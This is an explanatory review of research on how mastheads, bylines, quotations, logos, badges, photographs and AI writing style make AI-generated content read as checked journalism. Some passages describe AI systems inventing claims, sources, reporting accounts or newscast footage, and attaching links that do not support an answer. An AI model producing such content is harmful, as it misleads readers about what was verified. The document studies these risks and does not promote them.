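# Presentation cues that make AI-generated content read as authoritative reporting

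## What makes a text look like verified journalism?

Presentation cues are features of how content looks, sounds or reads, apart from what it claims, that people use to judge it. On a news page they include the masthead (the outlet's name across the top), the byline (the reporter's name), the dateline (the place the story comes from), quotations from officials and flat, neutral prose. On television they include the anchor, the desk and the strip of text along the bottom of the screen. These cues don't make a claim true, but people rely on them because they rarely see how a story came about, and because for most of the twentieth century the organisations that owned mastheads and studios were generally the ones that paid people to check things. AI systems can now write an article, answer a question or render a newscast with much the same cues, without anyone checking anything.

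### What newsrooms do before they publish

Verification means finding out whether a statement is true before publishing it. In *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, Kovach and Rosenstiel argue that it separates journalism from entertainment, propaganda, fiction and art.

Large newsrooms publish their rules for verifying stories. In its *Standards & Values*, the news agency Reuters asks reporters to use named sources wherever possible, cross-check what those sources tell them, and try to disprove a story as well as prove it. A story that rests on a single anonymous source needs special authorisation, and a supervisor can ask the reporter who the source is. The American public broadcaster PBS says in its *Accuracy* standard that producers should be able to identify the source of every fact they assert and explain why that source is reliable. Breaking news and controversial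 assertions generally need at least two independent, authoritative sources on the record. Both organisations require prompt and clear corrections, and Reuters accepts that it remains liable for accuracy even when a named source supplied the information.

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in newsrooms, divides editorial authority into the right to decide what to publish, a recognised claim to know, and responsibility for the result. A language model can produce a finished article with none of these behind it. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett tells Associated Press staff to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as "unvetted source material", which means checking it from the start, however finished it looks.

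Journalists check facts less consistently than their rulebooks require. Ivor Shapiro and colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian journalists about how they had checked particular stories, and Poynter (2013) reported the results. Nearly all the journalists asked sources to spell their own names. Some recorded and transcribed their interviews, while others rarely used a recorder. They generally did not check what sources said about their own pasts. The journalists were describing their work from memory, so they may have overstated how much they checked. Even a genuine masthead is therefore only evidence that somebody probably did some checking.

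Readers see almost none of the reporting process. In Nieman Lab's *How do newsrooms talk to readers when they've really screwed up?* (2022), Joshua Benton notes that reporters quote the people they reached and leave out the ones who never called back, and that readers' trust comes mostly from the publisher's brand. Newsrooms tend to show their process only after a disaster. When *The New York Times* found that its reporter Jayson Blair had faked his reporting, it published a 7,262-word account under seven bylines and told readers about the more than 150 interviews behind it. Blair's own stories had appeared under a real masthead with a real byline, and readers had no way to tell them from the honest ones. Newsrooms also use a neutral voice to signal that they followed objective methods, which Kovach and Rosenstiel call "a veneer covering something hollow" when there is no verification underneath.

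### Credibility, cues and heuristics

Researchers use "credibility" to mean a judgement that readers make, so a false text can be highly credible. Source credibility is how far readers see the author or outlet as trustworthy and expert, and message credibility is how far they see the content as accurate and believable. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) trace the study of source credibility back to Hovland and Weiss. In 1951, Hovland and Weiss attributed the same content to a respected expert and to an untrustworthy source, and got very different ratings. For message credibility, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues cite a 2016 measure by Appelman and Sundar that asks readers how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a text.

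Hovland and Weiss also found a "sleeper effect", in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more believable over time because people forget where they came across it.

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces checking, such as "a known outlet printed it, so it is true". The reader already holds the heuristic, and a cue on the page or screen triggers it.

Experiments on news cues draw on two accounts of how presentation affects readers' judgements, and *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) sets out both. The first is about how much effort readers make. The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology, holds that people sometimes take a "central route" and evaluate what a message claims, and sometimes take a "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as an attractive speaker or the colour of the font. The heuristic-systematic model makes nearly the same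 distinction. In Sundar's simplest example, a reader glances at a long article, applies the rule "length implies strength", and concludes that the case is strong without having read it. Readers use such a shortcut only if they notice the cue while making the judgement, and if the rule comes readily to mind and fits the matter at hand.

Careful readers use heuristics too. They may treat a medical association's endorsement of a piece of advice as one piece of evidence and keep thinking. More often, in Sundar's account, people do not notice the shortcut and can report only that the message feels credible. This is a good reason to trust experiments over surveys that ask people why they believe things, although people can name some obvious cues. In an early survey of more than 2,500 people about website credibility, nearly half of the open-ended comments mentioned how the site looked.

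The other account is about the medium. Sundar argues that technology itself supplies many of the cues, through four kinds of capability whose initials give the MAIN model its name:

- **Modality** is the form of the content: text, sound, pictures or video.
- **Agency** is who or what appears to be the source, which online might be a reporter, an outlet, a crowd of other users or the computer.
- **Interactivity** is what the user can do, such as click, type or ask a question.
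- **Navigability** is the way a site helps people find their way around.

Each capability offers cues, and each cue triggers a heuristic that people use to judge the content's quality and then its credibility. An official source triggers the authority heuristic. Video triggers the realism heuristic, which Sundar described as "seeing is believing" in an interview with PIL, a research project on how students handle information. A website laid out like a newspaper triggers the "old-media heuristic" because people associate newspapers with strict gatekeeping.

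The machine heuristic matters most for AI. It is the belief that machines are neutral and accurate, so a story chosen by a computer must be free of ideological bias. Sundar and Nass showed people identical online news stories and told them that editors, other users, the participants themselves or the computer had selected the stories. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. Stories credited to other users did better still, which Sundar attributes to the "bandwagon heuristic", or following the crowd. The computer only selected stories, so the experiment doesn't directly show how people would rate stories written by a computer.

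*Machine heuristic (2024)* used three surveys with 1,129 respondents in total to develop a seven-item scale for how strongly a person holds the machine heuristic. Respondents described machines as expert, efficient and fair, but also as rigid, superfluous and complex, so the same cue may raise one reader's trust and lower another's. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) reported an experiment with 1,000 people in which credibility scores from an AI system influenced judgements of political news more than likes and shares did. The machine heuristic could explain this, but a score is also a piece of advice, and people follow advice for many reasons.

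A weakness of the MAIN model is that it lists many heuristics, some of which make opposite predictions, without settling which one prevails. The realism heuristic predicts that people will trust video over text. But Sundar reports that in several studies with college-age participants, text, with or without pictures, drew better evaluations than audio or video, and attributes this to the old-media heuristic, since the material was news or educational content. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory that can explain either result cannot rank the cues. Ranking them requires experiments that vary one feature of a page at a time.

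### Why the cues used to carry information

*The science of fake news* (Lazer, Baum and colleagues, 2018) briefly traces how the look of news became linked to the checking behind it. Journalists adopted norms of objectivity and balance partly in reaction to First World War propaganda, which many of them had helped to spread, and partly in reaction to the rise of corporate public relations in the 1920s. Local and national oligopolies in printing and broadcasting kept those norms in place. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, print also helped by fixing editorial choices in a durable form and tying the institution's voice to identifiable people.

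A newspaper with a masthead had presses, delivery vans, a payroll and a reputation that a bad mistake could damage. Few people would take on that expense and risk to publish something they had not checked, so judging a text by the look of the page was a crude test that usually gave the right answer.

When journalism becomes easier to imitate, looking like a newspaper report becomes a less reliable sign that an article was checked, even if newsrooms check as carefully as before. In a hypothetical example, a reader comes across 1,000 articles that look like newspaper reports, 980 from newsrooms that check their work and 20 from imitators. A reader who trusts the look is right 98% of the time. If the imitators increase their output to 980 articles and the newsrooms change nothing, the reader is right half the time. This calculation assumes that the reader is as likely to see any given imitation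 as any given newsroom article, which may not be true. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people encounter misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed.

Even before generative AI, it had become inexpensive to build a website that looked like a professional news organisation's, as Lazer and colleagues wrote in 2018. Filling the site still took labour, because it needed hundreds of fluent articles, quotations, staff biographies and a presenter who could read a script to camera. AI systems now produce all of that for very little money.

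The cues have never persuaded everyone equally. Lazer and colleagues report that between 1997 and 2016 the share of Democrats with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 64% to 51%, while the share of Republicans fell from 41% to 14%. For a reader who distrusts the press, a famous masthead may make a story less credible.

Lazer and colleagues define fake news as fabricated information that copies the form of the news media's output but not its organisational process or intent. Their definition depends on the publisher, and they recommend classifying publishers rather than individual stories. This fits a site set up to deceive, but it fits less well when a chatbot makes up a fact while answering an ordinary question. The answer has the form of news without the process, but nobody meant to mislead, although the reader is no better off for that.

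### One false claim in four formats

Each format below presents the same invented claim about an invented town: "Inspectors have found lead in the tap water at three schools in Eastmere." Because the claim stays the same, any difference in how many people believe it is due to the presentation. Most of the experiments use the same logic.

The baseline format is a **bare sentence**, where someone posts the claim with no name, outlet or link. Nothing in the format suggests that anyone checked the claim, and nobody did. Many readers may still believe it. Tulin and colleagues draw on truth-default theory, which holds that people passively accept most of what they are told, and cite evidence that people question the truth of information unprompted less than 10% of the time. The wording also makes the claim a little more believable, because "inspectors" and "three schools" sound like details that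 must have come from a source.

Presented as a news article, the same claim runs to 400 words under the masthead of the *Eastmere Courier*, with a byline, a dateline and a quotation from a water official. Readers can infer from the masthead that an editor approved the story and that a newsroom will correct any errors, and from the quotation that a reporter called the official and wrote down the answer. Reuters notes that readers take a byline and dateline to mean that the writer was there. The old-media and authority heuristics both apply. In fact, nobody went to Eastmere, called the official or asked for the laboratory results, and there is no one to respond if a parent writes in to complain.

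**A chatbot answer with links.** A parent asks a chatbot whether the water at Eastmere's schools is safe. The reply states the claim in two calm sentences and attaches three links. The reader is likely to infer a different sort of check, in which the system searched widely, read the linked pages, and confirmed that they support its answer. The machine heuristic adds the impression that a computer has no stake in the matter. The links can also reassure a reader who never clicks them, because they seem to offer a way to verify the answer. In this example, neither a person nor a machine compared the claim with the pages. Two of them are about other towns, and the third is the *Eastmere Courier* article, which was also unchecked.

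In an eight-second AI-generated newscast, an anchor at a desk reads the claim while a caption repeats it and footage shows a gloved hand filling a sample bottle at a school tap. Viewers can infer that a camera crew visited the school, a producer cleared the script and a broadcaster with a reputation to protect aired it, though no crew or producer existed. The realism heuristic applies to the footage, since people seem to be watching the test take place. PBS tells its producers to try to make sure that outside video has not been manipulated, for example by checking its metadata, the information stored in the file about its origin. A viewer scrolling on a phone is unlikely to do that. Unless the clip is labeled as AI-generated, the viewer has little to go on, and eight seconds leave hardly any room for the name of an inspector or laboratory that a suspicious person could look up.

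## Which features of a news page raise readers' trust?

Researchers test a cue by randomly assigning readers to versions of the same text that differ in one feature of presentation, then comparing the ratings. They usually report the difference as a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the gap between the average ratings divided by the spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the average reader who saw the cue gives a higher rating than about 58% of those who didn't, so most readers' judgements would be much the same without the cue.

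Most of the experiments pay people to judge headlines, short posts or single articles. A person scrolling through a news feed probably gives the same cues less attention.

### Outlet name and logo

*How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026) pooled 18 studies with 14,188 participants. Cues about the source, such as an expert or official author, raised perceived credibility by an average of g = 0.41. An older meta-analysis of source credibility and attitude change found an effect of 0.35 to 0.42, so the average has held up reasonably well. But results in the 18 studies ranged from no effect to about 0.8, and such averages combine famous newspapers, doctors and government agencies.

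In the third experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020), 64 people at the University of Mannheim judged 60 headlines in a Facebook-like layout, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Each headline carried the name and logo of a real news outlet, the name and logo of an invented outlet, or no source. Participants rated headlines from real outlets as truer, at 3.90 on average against 3.49 for headlines with no source. Headlines from invented outlets averaged 3.43, not measurably different from those with no source, even though participants rated the invented outlets only 3.5 out of 9 for trustworthiness and the real ones 7.0.

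This result may understate the harm imitation mastheads can do, because the researchers kept only invented names that a pre-test group had rated below the middle of the trust scale. They also showed every participant a mixture of real and invented outlets, with pairs as close as CNN and "KKN", which makes a fake easier to notice. A bland local name like the *Eastmere Courier*, seen on its own, could well earn more trust.

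A real outlet's name raises readers' trust in false news only slightly. Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, showed 10,541 people false headlines either with the name of a real American outlet or without one. Naming an outlet raised perceived reliability by d = 0.15. Among participants who identified as liberal or conservative, only outlets that shared their politics raised it (d = 0.17).

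The effect was about ten times larger in a separate experiment in which Traberg and colleagues told people how credible the outlet was. Before judging a fictitious outlet's headlines, 790 American liberals and conservatives read a description of it with a meter that rated its credibility. False headlines from the "credible" outlets scored far higher than those from the others (d = 1.55). Few readers see a credibility meter on a news site, and participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, so the result is better read as an upper limit on how much a source can matter once readers are sure what it is.

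*Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) provides the main evidence against a strong logo effect. In the first experiment, 562 Americans saw 24 real headlines, half true and half false, formatted as Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, as Facebook then displayed it, and a third saw a large banner with the publisher's logo. Accuracy ratings and willingness to share did not differ significantly between the groups, for true or false headlines. A second experiment with 1,845 people compared the grey type with the banner and again found no significant difference. The banner also did not help people with or without a college degree, or supporters of either party.

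Dias and colleagues then asked why showing a publisher's logo had little effect. They had some people rate how much they trusted each publisher and others rate the accuracy of its headlines with the publisher's name removed. The two sets of ratings were correlated, at 0.73 for the original 24 headlines and at 0.53 and 0.43 in two larger sets of surveys, which used 600 headlines from 60 outlets. Trusted outlets mostly published headlines that sounded plausible, and distrusted outlets mostly published headlines that didn't, so readers learned little from the logo that they had not already gathered from the words.

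The publisher's name should therefore affect belief when readers' trust in the publisher doesn't match the headline's plausibility, and a final experiment with 2,007 people found that it did. Naming a trusted publisher raised belief in its implausible headlines, and naming a distrusted publisher lowered belief in its plausible ones. The drop in belief isn't necessarily an improvement. Dias and colleagues fact-checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites and found 65 entirely true and 34 partly or wholly false. They could not settle the other 21.

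This also accounts for much of the disagreement with Nadarevic and colleagues, who chose headlines that a pre-test group had rated near the middle of the truth scale. They showed each headline under a real outlet to some participants and under an invented outlet, or none, to others. The wording gave participants no clue to whether a headline was true, so they used the logo. Dias and colleagues instead kept each headline with its real publisher.

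The Dias experiments used headlines from 2017 and 2018, when fabricated stories were often outlandish enough to recognize as false. If a site used AI to produce dull, plausible copy, readers could no longer tell from how a headline sounds what kind of site published it. They would then have more reason to look at the publisher's name, and the best available estimate for an unfamiliar name is the Mannheim result of no effect in either direction. This is an inference, because none of the work discussed here repeats the Dias experiments with AI-written headlines.

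### Site design and interface layout

The usual evidence that design matters is an early survey from Stanford's research on web credibility, in which people often mentioned how a website looked. The survey recorded what people noticed and chose to write down, but it did not compare their trust in the same article under good and poor layouts.

In a July 2023 study, Huschens and colleagues presented short encyclopedia-style texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate in one of three settings: a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text. Each of the 606 participants saw only one setting and rated four texts from 1 to 5 on eleven adjectives, such as "accurate" and "honest". The median trustworthiness score was 4.25 in all three settings. The competence score was 4.25 for ChatGPT, 4.29 for plain text and 4.33 for Wikipedia, differences well within chance. Participants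 also spent about the same time reading and made about the same number of mistakes on comprehension questions in each setting.

The sample was big enough to detect a small effect, so the null result deserves some weight. However, the texts were accurate and uncontroversial, and their scores were above 4 out of 5, which left little room for a trusted layout to raise them. Layout might have mattered more for a disputed claim. None of the three settings was a news page, so the study did not test the old-media heuristic. Of the 606 participants, 157 had never used a chatbot application and only 33 used one daily. Most readers now know what a chatbot window looks like, and they may trust it more or less than people did then.

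### Bylines

A byline normally names a person. Most recent experiments have varied whether the byline mentions AI, so they give only indirect evidence of how much a reporter's name affects readers' trust.

The best-known experiment is described in the University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* (2024). Alyssa Appelman, Steve Bien-Aimé and two colleagues gave everyone the same story about the safety of the sweetener aspartame, with one of five bylines: a staff writer; a staff writer with an AI tool, with AI assistance or with AI collaboration; or AI alone. Dolan (2025), in *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests*, adds that the story was a lightly edited Associated Press article and that the 269 participants resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity.

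Most participants thought that humans had done most of the work, whichever byline they saw, and many assumed a human had been involved even when the story was "by AI". Mentioning AI lowered their opinion of the source and the author. The plain "staff writer" credit did not reassure readers either. Because it named no one, they took it to mean that AI had written at least part of the article, and some suspected the publisher of hiding something. Those who scored higher on media literacy tended to credit AI with the larger share of the text.

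The researchers also asked people to estimate what percentage of the article came from AI. The higher the estimate, the less credible they found the article, and Bien-Aimé concluded that what counted was "how much work they thought the human did". But the finding is a correlation, and in some cases a low opinion of the article may have led to the high estimate. Dolan reports that some participants found the writing poor and blamed AI for it, even under a human byline.

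All five versions lacked a reporter's name, so the experiment can't show how much a name would have helped. It does show that readers guess who wrote a story when the credit is anonymous, and that in the mid-2020s many of them guess it was AI.

Other results are less negative. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), a conference paper with preliminary results from 997 people, found that bylines crediting AI, or AI and a human together, made no significant difference to credibility compared with a human byline. Credibility fell when participants learned only later that AI had been used. The wording of the disclosure also seems to matter. Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider compared several ways of disclosing AI use in an experiment published in *Journalism* in 2026. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages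 labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those described as AI-assisted or AI-influenced. Participants' own knowledge of AI mattered less than the researchers had expected. These experiments are a small part of the research on AI labels.

### Quotations and named sources

In a small but classic 1998 experiment, Sundar gave 48 people online news stories, some with quotations from sources and some without. They rated the stories with quotations higher in credibility and quality, but did not like them any better.

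The first two experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues tested whether it matters who the named source is. They showed 87 Norwegian students 60 statements on subjects such as health and education. Some statements had the name of a relevant institution or scientific journal beneath them, some had an invented person with an irrelevant occupation, such as "Restorer Ingvild Fosse", and the rest had no source. The average truth ratings, out of 6, were 4.36 for statements attributed to institutions or journals, 4.06 for those with no source, and 3.73 for those attributed to the invented people. A repeat with 91 students gave almost the same pattern (4.55, 4.17 and 3.88).

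Naming a source can make a claim less believable. Attributing a claim about university enrolment to a random citizen makes it less believable than giving no source, while attributing it to a relevant institution raises belief by about a third of a point. The participants were mostly women in their late teens and early twenties at one university, and Cao and colleagues found that students respond about twice as strongly to credibility cues as other people do (g = 0.43 against 0.21). The attributions were also single lines under a statement, without quotation marks or a reporter. The results support the idea that the official in a news story lends it some authority, but the study didn't test a full article with quotations throughout. Citations in chatbot answers also raise the question of whether the linked page supports the claim.

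### Photographs that add no evidence

A photograph can make a claim seem true without being evidence for it. In the experiments that started this line of research, people judged whether trivia claims were true, such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. They judged claims true more often when they saw a picture of the subject, such as macadamia nuts, even though the picture didn't help them decide whether the claim was true. Psychologists call this effect "truthiness". Their usual explanation, ease of processing, is that the picture makes the subject easier to call to mind and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

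The effect of a picture is small, averaging d = 0.23 in a small meta-analysis that Nadarevic and colleagues cite. It appears only when the picture relates to the claim and each person sees some claims with pictures and others without. One set of experiments found it for positive claims but not for negative ones, which matters because so much news is bad. On that evidence, a stock photo of a tap would do little to make the claim about lead in Eastmere's schools more believable.

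Nadarevic and colleagues expected pictures to make claims seem truer, an effect known as truthiness, but did not find this in three experiments. Average ratings with and without a picture were 4.06 and 4.04, 4.21 and 4.18, and 3.63 and 3.58. Participants saw claims both with and without pictures, so the design can't explain the missing effect, but the sample sizes might. The researchers planned for moderate effects, and with 64 to 91 people they could easily have missed one as small as 0.23. Similarly, an early experiment suggested that brain scans made the reasoning in neuroscience articles more convincing, but a large replication found little or no effect.

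Pictures may make readers trust news less. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis of how people judge headlines, measured how far readers lean towards disbelief. The lean was 0.23 in studies that used headlines alone. It was 0.22 higher in studies that added a picture, and 0.33 higher in those that added a picture and an opening summary. Readers were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. These comparisons are between different studies, and those with pictures may differ in other ways, for instance by imitating a Facebook post, which people may distrust in itself. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think that a stock photograph makes a news story much more believable. The experiments deliberately left out pictures that seem to show the event itself, so the finding may not apply to them.

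### A box that explains the reporting

Some outlets print a short paragraph with a story explaining whom the reporter spoke to, which documents they read, and what they couldn't confirm. It is one of the few cues that directly describe how the story was checked.

*Readers' perceived credibility of news stories with AI authorship*, a master's thesis from the University of Missouri, tested a box explaining how a story was reported with 262 people recruited online. Each person read three stories: one without the box, one with a low-transparency version and one with a high-transparency version, in a paragraph highlighted in yellow. The byline credited either a human or AI. The high-transparency box raised the credibility of the news and of the source compared with both other conditions, and it made people more inclined to act on the story. Human bylines also scored higher than AI bylines on both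 measures of credibility.

The thesis abstract reports which differences were significant but not how large they were, so the size of the box's effect can't be compared with that of a logo or a photograph. Highlighting makes a paragraph hard to miss, and because everyone saw all three versions, the contrast between a story with a full explanation and one with none would have been obvious. Both features of the design would tend to enlarge the effect. On an ordinary news page, many readers would never reach the box.

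The experiment measured the effect of a box describing the reporting, and readers could not confirm that the reporting took place. An AI system can invent a detailed account of interviews as easily as it can invent the interviews themselves. When the box comes from a real newsroom, a sceptical reader can follow up the details. On a fabricated page it would presumably raise trust in the same way, at least until somebody checked.

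### Likes and verification badges

Experiments offer little evidence that likes raise readers' trust, although the "bandwagon heuristic" suggests they should. Traberg and colleagues showed 7,788 people false headlines with high counts of likes, retweets and comments, with low counts, or with the counts cropped out. Headlines with high and low counts received the same ratings, and both were rated lower than headlines without counts (d = −0.28 and −0.22). The researchers suspect that the counts made the headlines look more like social media and so less trustworthy. They recruited participants through a website that teaches about misinformation, so the sample may have been unusually wary. A smaller experiment with 628 people found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

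Like counts also did not change what people thought the public believed. Direct statements about other people's beliefs had more effect. In an experiment with 730 people, Traberg and colleagues told some participants what percentage of earlier participants had endorsed each false headline. When most had endorsed it, participants rated the headline as more reliable than the control group did (d = 0.43). Comments that implied belief, such as a worried remark from a new mother, had a significant effect only after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check.

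Cao and colleagues found that social cues as a whole had a small effect (g = 0.19), less than half that of source cues, although they also counted cues such as how recently someone updated a post. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a 2023 review, describes similarly mixed findings for willingness to share. Hoq and colleagues also found in an experiment that an AI credibility score influenced people more than likes and shares did.

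Verification badges have a stronger record of raising trust, though some of that trust is misplaced. A platform's identity badge confirms that an account belongs to the person it names, not whether its posts are true. In *Virtual lab coats*, Geels, Graßl and colleagues (2024) showed 525 people in Britain a single fictional tweet from an unknown author, making either a health claim about coffee or a claim about grocery bills. The author had no badge, an identity badge, or a credential badge confirming employment at a hospital.

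When readers first saw the tweet, the identity badge made the author seem more credible and the health claim more believable, but its effect on belief in the grocery claim was unclear. The hospital badge raised belief in both claims, even though working in a hospital doesn't qualify someone to predict food prices. Geels and colleagues call this the "virtual lab coat effect". After they explained what each badge meant and showed the tweet again, the effects grew instead of becoming more selective, and even the identity badge increased belief in both claims.

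This finding weakens the hope that verification will help readers judge content, but it needs qualification. Only 38.5% of participants could correctly say which badge they had seen. In a follow-up with 590 people and a more generic social media post, the badges' effects at first look were unpredictable. The two errors, confusing a genuine account with a true message and trusting irrelevant credentials, showed up clearly only after the explanation. Earlier studies had found that identity badges had no effect, though at least one of them measured belief partly through willingness to share, and people often don't share what they believe. In November 2022, after Twitter started selling its blue badge for $8, impersonators bought it to pose as companies. Many readers believed them, and the companies' share prices fell.

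### Test material written by people and by AI

The findings on logos and photographs come from text that people wrote. The headlines in the experiments by Dias and colleagues date from 2018 or earlier, and Nadarevic and colleagues took most of their statements from the internet before chatbots were common. The Kansas researchers used the same news agency article under all five bylines, so the text was human-written even when the byline credited AI. Their results show how people react to a claim of AI authorship, but not to AI writing itself.

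Two of the experiments used AI-written text. Half of the texts in Huschens and colleagues' experiment came from ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5), and readers found them as competent and trustworthy as the Wikipedia originals in all three layouts. *The credibility of blogs written by generative AI*, another Missouri thesis, gave 220 people business blog posts written by a human or by AI, with a label that named the author correctly or incorrectly. It found no significant differences between human and AI sources in source credibility, message credibility or persuasion.

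On this evidence, cues outside the text, such as a logo, should affect trust in much the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the article, provided readers can't tell which. The finding least likely to carry over to AI-generated articles is the close match between how trusted an outlet is and how plausible its headlines sound, because that match depends on unreliable publishers writing unconvincing copy.

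Cao and colleagues found that the effects of credibility cues shrank by about 0.02 for each later year of publication. Over ten years, that would remove roughly two thirds of their overall average of 0.31. The trend is uncertain because they had only 19 results, and it could reflect changes in how researchers run experiments as much as changes in readers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an effect measured in 1998 or 2012 is as large today.

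### The cues in order of evidence

The table ranks the cues by the strength of the evidence that each one raises trust, and then by effect size, because a large effect from one unpublished thesis should count for less than a small one that studies find repeatedly. The ranking treats each cue separately, but a fabricated news page would combine most of them. Nadarevic and colleagues found that the effects of a credible source and repeated exposure to the same claim added up, so several weak cues might matter jointly. The experiments here don't settle whether this holds for a whole page.

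| Cue | Effect on trust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outlet that readers know and trust | Small on average; larger when the story itself gives little to go on; none found for invented outlets | Good: large experiments and a meta-analysis (Dias and colleagues; Traberg and colleagues; Cao and colleagues) |
| An expert or institution as the named source | Raises belief; an irrelevant person lowers it | Fair: two experiments on students (Nadarevic and colleagues) and Sundar's small one on quotations |
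| A verification or credential badge | Raises belief, even when irrelevant, most clearly after an explanation | Fair but inconsistent (Geels and colleagues) |
| A box explaining the reporting | Raises credibility when detailed; size unknown | Thin: one thesis (*Readers' perceived credibility of news stories with AI authorship*) |
| A photograph that adds no evidence | About 0.23 for trivia; none found for news headlines | Mixed (Nadarevic and colleagues; *Spotting false news and doubting true news*) |
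| Likes and shares | From slightly positive to slightly negative | Mixed, with the largest experiment negative (Traberg and colleagues) |
| A byline | Anonymous credits invite suspicion of AI; the benefit of a real name is unmeasured | Thin for any gain in trust (University of Kansas) |
| Site design and layout | None found between ChatGPT, Wikipedia and plain text | Thin: one experiment, without a news layout (Huschens and colleagues) |

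## Does AI-written prose pass for a reporter's work?

A news story pasted into a chat loses its logo and layout, and often its byline, so the wording is the main presentation cue left. The claim that AI prose "passes" for journalism may mean that readers rate it as well written, can't tell a machine wrote it, or believe it. Researchers test these claims with different questions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

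### The wording of hard news and of AI prose

Hard news, meaning reports on politics, the economy and social issues, follows a few firm conventions. It puts the most important information first and the rest in descending order of importance. *Designing Transparency Cues in Online News Platforms to Promote Trust* (2021) notes that this structure, which journalists call the inverted pyramid, is common in copy from agencies such as the Associated Press. The voice is impersonal, and reporters repeatedly tell readers where their information came from. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) used software to trace the sources in 9,051 articles. About half of the sentences had a source, and the first sentence was the most likely to have one.

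A reporter in the invented town of Eastmere might begin, "Inspectors have found lead in the tap water at three schools, the town's water officer said on Tuesday." A chatbot might begin, "The discovery of lead contamination at three Eastmere schools has raised significant concerns, highlighting the need for investment in ageing infrastructure." Both openings put the news first in an impersonal voice, but the chatbot's relies on abstract nouns such as "discovery" and "contamination", adds a comment that nobody made and gives no source.

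Corpus studies, which count features of wording across large collections of text, have measured the habits of AI-written prose. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts, including news stories, podcast transcripts and academic papers. They gave roughly the first 500 words of each to six models from OpenAI and Meta, asked for the next 500 in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. OpenAI's GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "contamination") 2.1 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses (such as those beginning with "highlighting") 5.3 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre.

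Much of this seems to come from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Meta's models wrote more like people before that training than after it. Tom Juzek, a linguist whom Marina Adami interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, suspects that the people who rate a model's answers during training are responsible. If they slightly prefer certain words, training can amplify the preference. In a small reconstruction of the process, Juzek and Zina Ward found that their raters preferred texts containing AI buzzwords.

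AI prose is also less personal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with AI had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than unaided essays. This change hurts an essay, but hard-news reports are already impersonal, so it probably helps AI prose sound like reporting.

The evidence on hedging is mixed. Reinhart and colleagues cite earlier work finding that ChatGPT used fewer words that signal how sure the writer is, and they found the same tendency in their own data. But GPT-4o used softening words such as "nearly" more often than people did, while Meta's models used them less often.

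Studies of news alone also find differences, but not always the same ones. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, gave six models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* stories and compared the paragraphs they produced with the real ones. The journalists varied their sentence lengths more, used a wider vocabulary and expressed more fear and disgust and less joy. The models used more pronouns than the journalists, the opposite of the pattern in the essays, perhaps because these models had not been instruction-tuned. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, also found systematic grammatical differences between real *New York Times* writing and imitations by six models.

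AI-written prose differs most clearly from a reporter's work in its attribution. *The Economist* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its own articles, and compared 1.2 million words of human and AI text. According to the extract in Gruber (2026), the AI versions had longer sentences, fewer commas and more words with Latin endings, and they did not quote experts. However, the models had only a short summary of each article, so they would have had to invent any experts they quoted.

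In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, Yang, Deng and Cheng (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek the who, what, when, where and why of eight published articles and asked for a news report on each. Phrases such as "according to" averaged 0.25 per article in DeepSeek's Chinese reports and 1.50 in the journalists'. In Vietnamese, the averages were 1.25 and 2.25.

A shortage of material can't be the whole explanation. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, had models rewrite complete Danish news articles. In a comparison with matched source material, DeepSeek-V3.2 left out named entities, such as the people and organisations a reader needs to check a story, at more than twice the rate of human adaptations.

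### How readers rate the writing

Blind comparisons go back to the automated journalism of the 2010s, when software slotted match results or weather data into ready-made sentences. *Believing Journalists, AI, or Fake News* (Kolo, Mütterlein and Schmid, 2022) reviews the early experiments. Clerwall gave 46 people an article about American football written by either a program or a journalist, and the ratings differed little. Graefe and colleagues found that readers rated computer-written articles slightly more credible but less readable than journalists' articles. A later meta-analysis found no difference in credibility but a large readability advantage for human writers, as one would expect when software writes from templates.

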